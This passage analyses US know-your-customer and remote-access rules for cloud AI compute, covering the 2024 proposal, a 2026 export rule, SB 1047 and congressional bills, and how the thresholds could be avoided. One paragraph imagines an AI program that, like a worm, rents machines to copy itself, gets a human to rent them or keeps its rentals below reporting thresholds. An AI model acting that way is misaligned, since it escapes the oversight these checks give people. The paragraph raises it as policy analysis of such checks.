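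These cases show that Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting compute, sometimes on a useful scale, but not how much they rented in total or how much less capable their models would have been without the rented compute.

### Attempts to close the gap

The 2021 order let Commerce block or restrict foreign accounts, using what it calls "special measures", in only two situations. Commerce could act against a whole country if significant numbers of people there obtained or resold American cloud services for hacking, or against particular foreigners with a record of such conduct. A Chinese lab that rented chips to train a model, without hacking anyone, would not have met either test. Even if one of the tests had been met, Commerce could not have restricted accounts at a foreign company's data center abroad.

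In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control the supply of advanced chips to almost the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, expanded the license requirement for these chips and created exceptions for buyers in countries that posed little risk. Foreign data centers could also apply for approval in advance. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that most companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, while approved data centers would have had until January 2026 to meet the rule's basic security obligations.

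The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It used the same 10^26 threshold as the 2023 order. A Chinese lab might still have trained such a model on rented chips in Virginia, but sending the weights to Beijing would have been an export. The bureau could therefore have controlled some training runs in American data centers without treating the rental itself as an export.

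On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, the bureau issued guidance on remote training. It warned that exporters might need a license to send chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would train AI models for customers from arms-embargoed countries and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans might also need a license to help with such training, which could include renting out machines in the United States. But few cloud companies would know that a customer's model was for a spy agency, and the guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial training.

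The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of restricted items as well as exports of those items, presumably including chips in American data centers. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have passed the second version by November 2026, when Commerce issued a rule of its own.

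### The 2026 remote access rule

Commerce published the rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. According to Johnson, Commerce relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment. The rule is an "interim final rule," which means it is binding before the agency considers public comments. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

The rule's central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the person doing so has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. The rule also covers "indirect" access, so a data center cannot avoid it merely by renting to a reseller that then serves a Chinese company. The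 Bureau of Industry and Security will review license applications case by case.

A significant amount is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's maximum speed with the precision of its calculations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the bureau counts it:

- **Linked data centers:** the bureau adds up capacity across sites that are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one large cluster between two connected buildings.
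- **Changes of use:** the rule still applies after a chip has arrived. If a Malaysian data center first serves only local banks and later takes on a large Chinese customer, whoever makes that change needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale.
- **Foreign equipment:** a covered American chip inside a foreign-made server still counts. The usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content is not available.

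The bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance might therefore keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but its supplier would need a license before ByteDance could use the same number to train a chatbot. The supplier would have to tell the two uses apart. It could use the measurements that help cloud companies recognise training, but these may not be enough, because recommenders also have to be trained.

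Data centers that were serving such companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". This odd penalty may reflect the limits of the bureau's power, since an operator that keeps renting out chips it already owns may not be exporting or transferring anything. But it will probably want newer chips eventually, and the bureau can stop it from getting them.

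In a separate part of the rule, the bureau requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. It says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the license if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. The bureau also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

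The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. If a Chinese lab trains a model in Virginia, the bureau can no longer use that control to stop the lab from sending the weights to China.

### Chips that never leave the United States

The new license requirement does not appear to cover chips in American data centers if no one has exported them. The bureau wrote that the requirement applies to data centers "wherever located", which on its own would include those in the United States, but someone must also export, reexport or transfer the chips. None of these happens when an American cloud company buys chips in the United States and installs them in Virginia.

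It probably makes no difference that Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, so shipping a chip from Taiwan to Virginia is not a reexport. An in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's descriptions of the rule support the same reading. The bureau refers repeatedly to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its announcement of the rule, it says the aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered agencies to use for artificial intelligence.) Wiley Rein also concludes that the bureau has narrowed its 2009 position but not entirely reversed it.

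A Chinese lab that wants 2,400 H100 chips in Malaysia now needs a supplier with a license, but it could rent the same number in Virginia from a supplier without one, unless that supplier knew of a prohibited purpose such as military intelligence. Because the 2024 proposal is not in force, the American supplier would also have no duty under the cloud rules to verify the lab's identity or report what it trained.

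One possible defense of this gap is that American authorities can more easily watch, subpoena or shut down a data center at home. But they need to know whom to watch, and the unfinished 2024 rule was supposed to provide that information.

### What companies must find out

The bureau requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This is much looser than the 2024 proposal, which required a minimum file and yearly certificates and set rules on passports.

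In practice, a chip exporter will have to ask a data center who its customers are, and the data center will have to ask its large customers where they and their ultimate parents are headquartered. If a customer resells compute, the data center will also need to know who the reseller's customers are. Not asking would be risky, because under the export regulations, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it.

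A supplier might check company registers and annual reports, look up the owners of private companies, and ask customers to promise in their contracts not to resell to Chinese companies. It would also have to watch for changes in ownership, because a Chinese company could later buy a customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve companies from the listed countries separate from the rest. This would make it easier to show that the Chinese share was below the threshold.

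A company's headquarters can be hard to determine. Stan calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. Investors in Shanghai could also found a company in Singapore that has no parent company. The bureau tells suppliers to look for Chinese ownership, but the license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the Singapore office really ran the business, a supplier might discover the Chinese owners and still not need a license.

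The bureau will learn about some of these customers when suppliers apply for licenses. It will learn much less about a data center whose operator decides it does not need a license, or about a large customer from Britain or Japan.

### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 of them:

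12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI labs. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the example of the British lab, 760 chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 per second and need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that the 2023 order used to define a large training run. At the lower speed that Heim and colleagues assumed, the chips would need more than 19 years.

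A cluster below the new threshold can still train a useful model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as the H100. Together the chips had about 32 million TPP, more than twice the threshold. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 chips, few enough to stay below the threshold, could supply in five months. A company willing to wait that long could train a model like V3 without its supplier needing a license, though it would have no chips left over for experiments.

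Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. An Nvidia B200 chip has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would total about seven times the threshold.

TPP is easier to apply than a limit on training compute. A supplier can multiply the number of chips by a published figure before a customer moves in, without estimating how many operations a model will need. The rule for counting customers is less clear. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. The word "aggregate" and Morrison Foerster's reference to "companies" suggest that the supplier should add them up, but the bureau also refers to compute for "an entity". In their comments, operators will probably ask the bureau to settle this.

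A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centers. This would work for separate experiments or for running finished models. To train one model across all the sites, the company would have to connect them closely, which might turn them into linked data centers.

### The two rules compared

The table sets the 2024 proposal beside the rule that Commerce issued nearly three years later.

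| | 2024 proposed rule | 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | American cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered chips, including foreign data centers |
| Customers of concern | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in a listed country |
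| Countries | All foreign countries, including allies | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
| Trigger | A foreign account for identity checks; training a large AI model for reports | Knowledge that a data center will provide those companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Duty | Verify, keep records and report | Investigate customers and get a license |
| Uses | Any use for identity checks; training models that could help hackers for reports | Any use except commercial recommender systems |
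| Chips in US data centers | Covered | Apparently not covered if no one has exported them |
| Status in December 2026 | Still a proposal | In force |

The two rules would often treat the same customer differently. The Delaware subsidiary of a widely held Chinese corporation might escape verification under the 2024 proposal, but it clearly falls under the 2026 rule if it rents enough chips in Malaysia. The 2024 proposal would have covered a British lab, while section 744.24 lets it rent as many chips as it likes.

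### Reactions

In its announcement, the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which surprised some specialists. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in Stan's report. The unusual authorship suggests that the White House and the Treasury wanted direct control over the rule's contents, though it does not affect the duties in the rule.

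Lawyers for the industry concentrated on the cost and uncertainty of complying. Morrison Foerster expects major implications for a broad set of industries and calls the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key issues for public comment. In the rule, the bureau also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely, and the firm considers these claims "contestable". The claims might expose operators that relied on the 2009 opinion to questions about deals they thought were legal.

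Two Singaporean ministries responded that they were consulting companies about the effects on business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They added that they did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

On November 17, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the ministry also said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, who were due to meet within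 days.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a fairly accurate description of the rule, whether or not the rule is justified. When a Malaysian company rents a server in Malaysia to a Chinese company, neither company is American and nothing crosses the American border, but the United States claims authority over the deal because the chips were made using American technology.

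## Proposals to check domestic customers too

Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 remote access rule would require anyone to report a Californian lab that rented 20,000 chips in Virginia and trained a very large model on them. Microsoft, the California Legislature and two groups of researchers have proposed checks that could cover this lab. Most of these checks are based on how much compute a customer uses, whatever the customer's nationality.

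### Checks above a compute threshold

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out an early, detailed proposal for the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check any customer whose compute passed a threshold. It suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had used that much compute. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute.

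A provider would add up each customer's compute from its bills, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the Californian lab's chips performed a combined 8 × 10^18 useful operations per second, the lab would set off the warnings after about 14 and 23 days and reach the threshold after 29. If it had not passed the checks by then, the provider would cut off its access. The provider would usually know much earlier, because a customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team.

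The information collected on each customer could be more intrusive than under the 2024 proposal. Egan and Heim's list includes the company's directors and senior managers, and the home address, date of birth and government identification number of each beneficial owner. The customer would also explain in general terms how it planned to use the compute, and the provider would watch for use that did not match.

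The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested warning signs concern foreign ties, such as being on the Entity List (Commerce's list of restricted foreign organisations) or large flows of data to a country of concern. A wholly American lab would match mainly if its funding was unclear or it asked for far more compute than current leading models needed. The provider would therefore identify every developer above the threshold, but might report few of the American ones to Commerce.

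Egan and Heim thought Commerce might be able to build the scheme on Trump's 2021 order, and suggested a new executive order if that was not enough. This was optimistic, since an order under IEEPA probably cannot apply to a customer with no foreign connection. In March 2024 Heim, Egan and colleagues concluded that the government would probably need new legislation.

### Wider duties for cloud companies

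In May 2023 Microsoft proposed rules it called "KY3C" (know your cloud, customers and content) in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The developer of a powerful model would have to know which cloud the model was trained and run on. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know the customer's identity. Videos and recordings made by AI would carry labels to inform the public.

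The checks Microsoft suggested would cover customers who use a finished model as well as those who rent chips. A year later, Microsoft called the data collection in the 2024 proposal burdensome. The two positions are consistent, because checking a few users of advanced AI costs a cloud company much less than keeping a file on every foreign account.

Heim and colleagues went further and proposed four roles for cloud companies. A provider would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of large users, verify what those users told the government, and enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off compute. For example, the provider could pause the Californian lab's run if it exceeded the approved size. To protect customers' privacy, the provider might report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

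### California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring customer checks by law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024. Most of the bill would have regulated AI developers, but section 22604 would have imposed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. A California State Assembly committee described these duties as "know your customer" requirements.

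The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". At first this meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, or a substantially retrained version of one. The operator had to have written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
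- check the information again before each later use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

Much of the list matches Trump's 2021 order almost word for word, including the item on cryptocurrency wallets. The legislature applied a set of records designed for tracing foreign hackers to large AI customers of any nationality. It did not require information about beneficial owners, which matters less when nobody has to decide whether a customer is foreign.

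The bill also copied a weakness from Biden's 2023 order. It covered a cluster only if its theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second, so a customer could have used 60,000 H100 chips to train a model with 10^26 operations, and the operator would not have had to ask who was renting them.

The fines were small for this market. An operator would pay up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

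Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He gave no reason specific to the customer checks, but the same size and cost threshold triggered them, so his objection to it applies to them too.

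California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later without the customer checks, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't have them either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that both laws place duties only on developers. The checks may have been dropped with little dispute, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* does not list them among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that legislators dropped, such as yearly audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

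One provision of SB 53 could revive interest in cloud records. California's technology department must regularly consider whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model meets it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A cloud company's bills would be one way to verify this, though the law doesn't require cloud companies to supply them.

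### Bills in Congress

Congress can regulate American customers without declaring an emergency, but the main federal bill with customer checks, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, applied them only to foreigners. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced it in December 2024. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations before their release. Developers of any nationality would have had to test these models for chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking risks. The office could have banned a model, and anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have faced up to ten years in prison.

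Cloud companies and chip sellers, however, would have followed know-your-customer standards only "when transacting with foreign persons". The bill defined a US person much as the 2024 proposal did. The sponsors' summary, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, presents these standards as a way to protect industry from foreign adversaries. The senators thus kept Biden's division, in which American developers are responsible for their own compliance and cloud companies for checking foreign customers. The bill lapsed two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended.

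A bill from Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer has a similar aim. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, it would require American cloud companies to find out whether specified foreign entities were using American data centers to train AI models. The companies might have to question some American customers, but only to find out whether a foreigner was behind them.

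The leading bills of late 2026 concentrate on models and their developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would identify domestic developers differently. Large developers would have to join a public registry and disclose their beneficial owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The registry would help Commerce identify only the developers that register, whereas a cloud company could report one that had not.

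### The case for including Americans

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether a lab in California or London trained it. An American developer can also lose its model to thieves or misjudge what the model can do. If the reports are meant to warn officials about dangerous models, there is no safety reason to leave out the country where many of the leading developers work.

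A universal rule would also remove most of the problem of sorting Americans from foreigners. A provider would still have to look into ownership if the government wanted to know about foreign ties, and someone using a convincing stolen identity might still pass the checks.

With a high threshold, very few customers would face these checks. Commerce estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds for developers. Even at $4,500 per review, the highest figure in a bank survey cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, reviewing 15 customers would cost $67,500. Monitoring software and staff would add to this, but large providers already measure compute for billing. By comparison, American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in 2022, according to Egan and Heim.

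Egan and Heim add an unusual reason for checking everyone, since the customer might be an AI program. They imagine a model that, like a computer worm, tries to get more machines to copy itself onto. A rule about foreign persons does not fit such a customer well, but a provider that required proof of incorporation from everyone might stop it. A capable program could still get a human to rent the machines, or keep its own rentals below the threshold.

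Checks that apply only above a high threshold would not cover a hacker who rents one cheap server. Egan and Heim suggested combining light checks on all cloud customers with thorough checks on those above the threshold, but the light checks would bring back most of the burden that the threshold avoids.

### Objections

In a March 2024 letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised privacy concerns about an early version of SB 1047. Cluster operators would have had to collect personal information, keep records for seven years and give them to state officials on request (EFF, 2024). The final bill was milder because it let operators accept company contact details from a corporate customer instead of an individual's name. Operators still had to log internet addresses, which could show when and roughly where particular employees worked.

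Privacy and anonymous speech are much stronger reasons to oppose checks on every account than to oppose checks only above a high threshold. A dissident can publish a website from a single server using far fewer than 10^26 operations. The supplier of a company that spends $100 million on compute probably already knows who its customer is.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also build their own AI models. A lab that had to explain its plans to one of them might reveal them to a competitor. The provider already knows how many chips the lab uses and for how long, so the new risk comes mainly from the lab's statement of purpose and its answers to any follow-up questions. The lab could send both directly to the government, and the provider could confirm the amount of compute.

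Providers might also have to share customer information with one another to catch a training run split across several providers. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

Some critics might accept the checks themselves but fear that a government would use them to decide who may do AI research. A list of everyone training large models would help officials do this, and some supporters want them to have that power. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include customer checks among the tools for a worldwide "pause button" that would prevent training above a set amount of compute. They want the checks for this purpose because they fear that people could lose control of more powerful systems.

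A duty to keep records would not by itself let officials stop a training run, but SB 1047 would also have required operators to build a way to shut a customer down. The enforcement role that Heim and colleagues propose would involve using it. A law could reduce the risk of abuse by specifying when the government may order a shutdown and giving the customer a right of appeal.

The government also knows who the main American developers are without asking their cloud companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Reports from cloud companies would add few names, but they would be more useful for checking how much compute the developers use and for finding any that officials have missed.

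### Developers with their own data centers

Customer checks cannot reveal a training run that a company carries out on its own machines, because the company does not open an account with a cloud provider, sign a rental contract or receive a bill.

This matters because several leading American developers own much of their compute. The table is based on company announcements through the end of 2025. Many of the contracts run for several years, and they cover both training new models and running finished ones for users.

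| Developer | Main source of compute | Details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented | Agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon |
| Anthropic | Rented | Agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and to use up to a million Google chips; also planned $50 billion of data centers for its own use |
| Google | Owned | Trains its Gemini models on its own chips |
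| Meta | Mostly owned | Also agreed to buy up to $14.2 billion of computing from the cloud company CoreWeave |
| xAI | Mostly its own | Built the Colossus cluster in Memphis |

A domestic rule would therefore produce independent records for two of these five developers, some for Meta, and few or none for the others. Even the records for OpenAI and Anthropic would not be fully independent, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves.

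The government would learn most from the rule about secretive companies that rent computing power. One example is Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the company's value at $32 billion and its website at about 320 words. Google announced in April 2025 that the company was using its chips, so Google could tell the government how much computing power the company used. Officials know that this company exists, but they might not know about a lab that raised its money more quietly.

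Such a lab would still need a lot of money. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes about 130 million chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost about $260 million. If computing became 30 percent cheaper each year, the same run would cost about $90 million after three years. More unfamiliar companies could then afford it, and reports from cloud companies would become more useful. But SB 1047's checks would no longer have covered the run by then, because it would have cost less than $100 million.

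Several proposals are meant to cover developers' own machines. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor and record their own use as if they were customers, though they think this would probably need additional legal authority. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have required owners of data centers above 10^20 operations per second to report their name and the building's location, but not what they were training there.

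Another possibility is to check buyers of chips as well as renters. Heim and colleagues mention a registry of sales and transfers of the most advanced AI chips. It would show when Meta or xAI bought enough chips for a very large run, even if the company never rented a server. Google would be harder to cover because it designs its own AI chips, so the registry would also have to record deliveries from the factories that make them.

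## What the foreign focus shows about the purpose of the rules

Commerce had models for covering American customers when it wrote the 2024 proposed rule. Microsoft had suggested customer checks in May 2023 that did not depend on nationality, and Egan and Heim had published a full scheme later that year. A suspicious reader might conclude that officials were less interested in safety than in watching foreign rivals. In steps, the argument is:

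1. Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify and report only foreign customers.
2. The danger it described, a model that could help with cyberattacks, is the same whoever trains the model.
3. A government that wanted safety would therefore have covered American customers as well.

On this view, Commerce wanted compute visibility in order to compete with other countries, above all China.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish this conclusion. They would show that Commerce was not trying to make AI safer in general. But a government that wanted to catch foreign hackers and had no interest in who led the world in AI could have made the same distinction between Americans and foreigners.

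### Testing the premises

The first premise is accurate about the cloud proposal. Providers would question Americans only to establish that they and their owners were American, and would not report their AI training. But the premise is misleading about Biden's policy as a whole, because American developers had to report on themselves and share their safety test results. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of these reports, "Any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me," in an interview published as Reuters' *Eying China, US proposes ‘know your customer’ cloud computing requirements*.

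American developers had begun to answer Commerce's questions by September 2024, but no cloud company has ever had to file a report on a foreign customer's AI training. Under Biden, the government therefore learned more about American developers from its reporting rules than about foreign ones. A defender of the argument could reply that it concerns only the cloud rules. The premise would then hold, but the conclusion would be weaker because it would no longer explain why Biden wanted visibility into compute.

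The second premise leaves out intent. If two labs trained identical models, the one working for a hostile army would be more likely to use its model against American hospitals. The FBI can also search an office in California but not one in Beijing. Nationality is therefore a rough guide to how likely misuse is and how easily the government could respond.

A customer's nationality is a very rough guide to hostile intent. The proposal would have covered a British lab but exempted an American criminal. Some dangers, such as theft and accidents, also require no hostile intent by the developer. Heim and colleagues write that "significant AI-related risks may also arise from domestic AI development". Their claim is sound for theft and accidents but weaker for deliberate attacks.

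The third premise assumes that a government will do everything its aims require. Officials had two other reasons to leave Americans out of the cloud rules: the limits of IEEPA and the separate reports from developers. They may also have wanted to start with foreign customers because those customers do not vote and were the least able to object. American technology companies have lawyers and lobbyists. Reuters reported that Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade group, was already calling Biden's 2023 order "illegal".

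There is little in the proposal to suggest that Commerce saw the focus on foreign customers as a first step toward covering Americans too. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public dozens of questions, including what signs should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a large model, but it did not ask whether cloud companies should report Americans who did the same. It did ask whether to require simple checks for all prospective customers, such as confirming an email address or payment method, but these would help against hackers without giving officials any information about AI.

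The third premise is more convincing when applied to Trump's second term. He ended the instruction to collect developers' reports but kept his own order on foreign customers and added a rule about Chinese ones, so mandatory reports from American developers cannot explain his choices. Even so, his administration has pursued some oversight of American AI without using cloud companies, by setting up voluntary testing of advanced models and telling leading developers to hire safety auditors.

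### What officials said they wanted

The rules' purpose was clearest at the beginning. In the White House statement of January 19, 2021, Robert O'Brien warned that foreigners could use American servers to prepare attacks "with anonymity". He said the order would give the country's "network defenders and investigators an advantage", and he did not mention AI or China.

Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed three purposes in the draft regulation: to have providers keep records that help law enforcement, to stop foreigners from using American cloud services for hacking, and to "safeguard the national security of the United States". The first two are about hackers, while the third is broad enough to cover almost any security concern.

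Raimondo spoke much more openly about China. On December 2, 2023, she told a defense forum in California that her department needed more money to enforce its chip controls. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she said, according to Martin's *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023).

She connected this aim to the cloud on January 26, 2024, three days before Commerce published the proposal. She told Reuters that the government was trying to "deny China the compute power that they want", but asked "what good is that if they go around that to use our cloud". She also spoke of keeping out "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want". "Non-state actors" could include criminal gangs as well as terrorist groups, so her concern could also extend to hacking.

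On the same day, at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Raimondo sounded more like a safety regulator. She said the department was starting to require cloud companies to tell it "every time a non-U.S. entity" used their machines to train a large language model. She named no country, and she said the government was trying to balance "speeding up innovation while doing it safely", according to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

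She told Reuters that cloud companies should know "who their biggest customers are training the biggest models", and said of their reports: "What will we do with that information? It depends on what we find." If she meant this literally, Commerce wanted to see who was using the compute before deciding whether to investigate, restrict or regulate them.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal on January 29, Under Secretary Alan Estevez named only foreign hackers as its targets. In the bureau's announcement, he then described a broader approach to national security: to "do business wherever we can, and to protect what we must". This suggests the department was reluctant to drive away foreign customers in general.

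Observers disagreed about which aim mattered most. Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024) called the plan the next phase of a "tech war" with Beijing. Nover, in *Enter the cloud wars*, thought the plan was "aimed chiefly at keeping China at bay". But ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* said Commerce feared that customers would use American cloud services to carry out cyberattacks or to develop or run dangerous AI systems.

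These statements are hard to judge because each speaker had a reason to stress one threat over another. Raimondo made her strongest remark about China while asking for money in front of a defense audience, which gave her a reason to emphasize China. The bureau had a reason to emphasize hacking in the regulation, because its legal authority came from an emergency about hacking. It could have had China in mind without saying so.

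Even official explanations of the rule's purpose should be read with some caution. In the proposal's cost analysis, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the need for the rule by quoting a passage from Biden's 2023 order about the harms of irresponsible AI, including fraud, discrimination and displaced workers. Verifying a foreign customer's identity would not protect anyone's job. The bureau probably copied the passage because the order was one of the rule's two sources, so the passage is weak evidence that officials meant the rule to address those harms.

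### Congress and the second Trump administration

Members of Congress have been more consistent. Representative Josh Gottheimer said of his bill with John Moolenaar that adversaries, especially China, must not get around export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to Ripon Advance. In its announcement, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip Export Controls*, the House Select Committee on China likewise described a loophole "exploited by China". It added that without the bill, legal risks would keep discouraging companies from giving the government "customer content or records". Content could include a customer's code or training data, far more than the 2024 proposal would have asked for.

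The Remote Access Security Act also has support from both parties. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsored or cosponsored the Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the bill appeals broadly to China hawks, but that it faces resistance from industry groups and foreign governments wary of such a sweeping power over an international service.

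Trump's officials have been less absolute about China than Raimondo was. In January 2026 they agreed to consider licensing chips for China that include Nvidia's H200, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is somewhat more capable than the H100, which was already under export controls when Raimondo said China could not have "these chips". Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

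Under one of those conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter must show that the Chinese buyer has adopted compliance procedures that include screening its own customers. The American government would therefore rely partly on a Chinese company to find out who was using the chips. This makes little sense if the aim is to deny China compute altogether, but more sense if officials want to sell some chips, keep Chinese developers using American technology and prevent the most worrying uses.

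In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the remote access rule as a way to align controls on renting with controls on shipping. In the same announcement, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business. Neither aim concerns how safely anyone develops AI.

### What each purpose would require

Because officials gave several reasons, it helps to ask what they would have written if they had been pursuing only one of them.

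To trace hackers, the government would need checks on very small accounts, because an attack may need only one cheap server. It would want providers to collect names, payment details and internet addresses and keep them long enough for an investigation. It would have no reason to favour allies, since a hacker can rent a server from anywhere. Ideally it would check Americans too, to stop hackers from posing as them.

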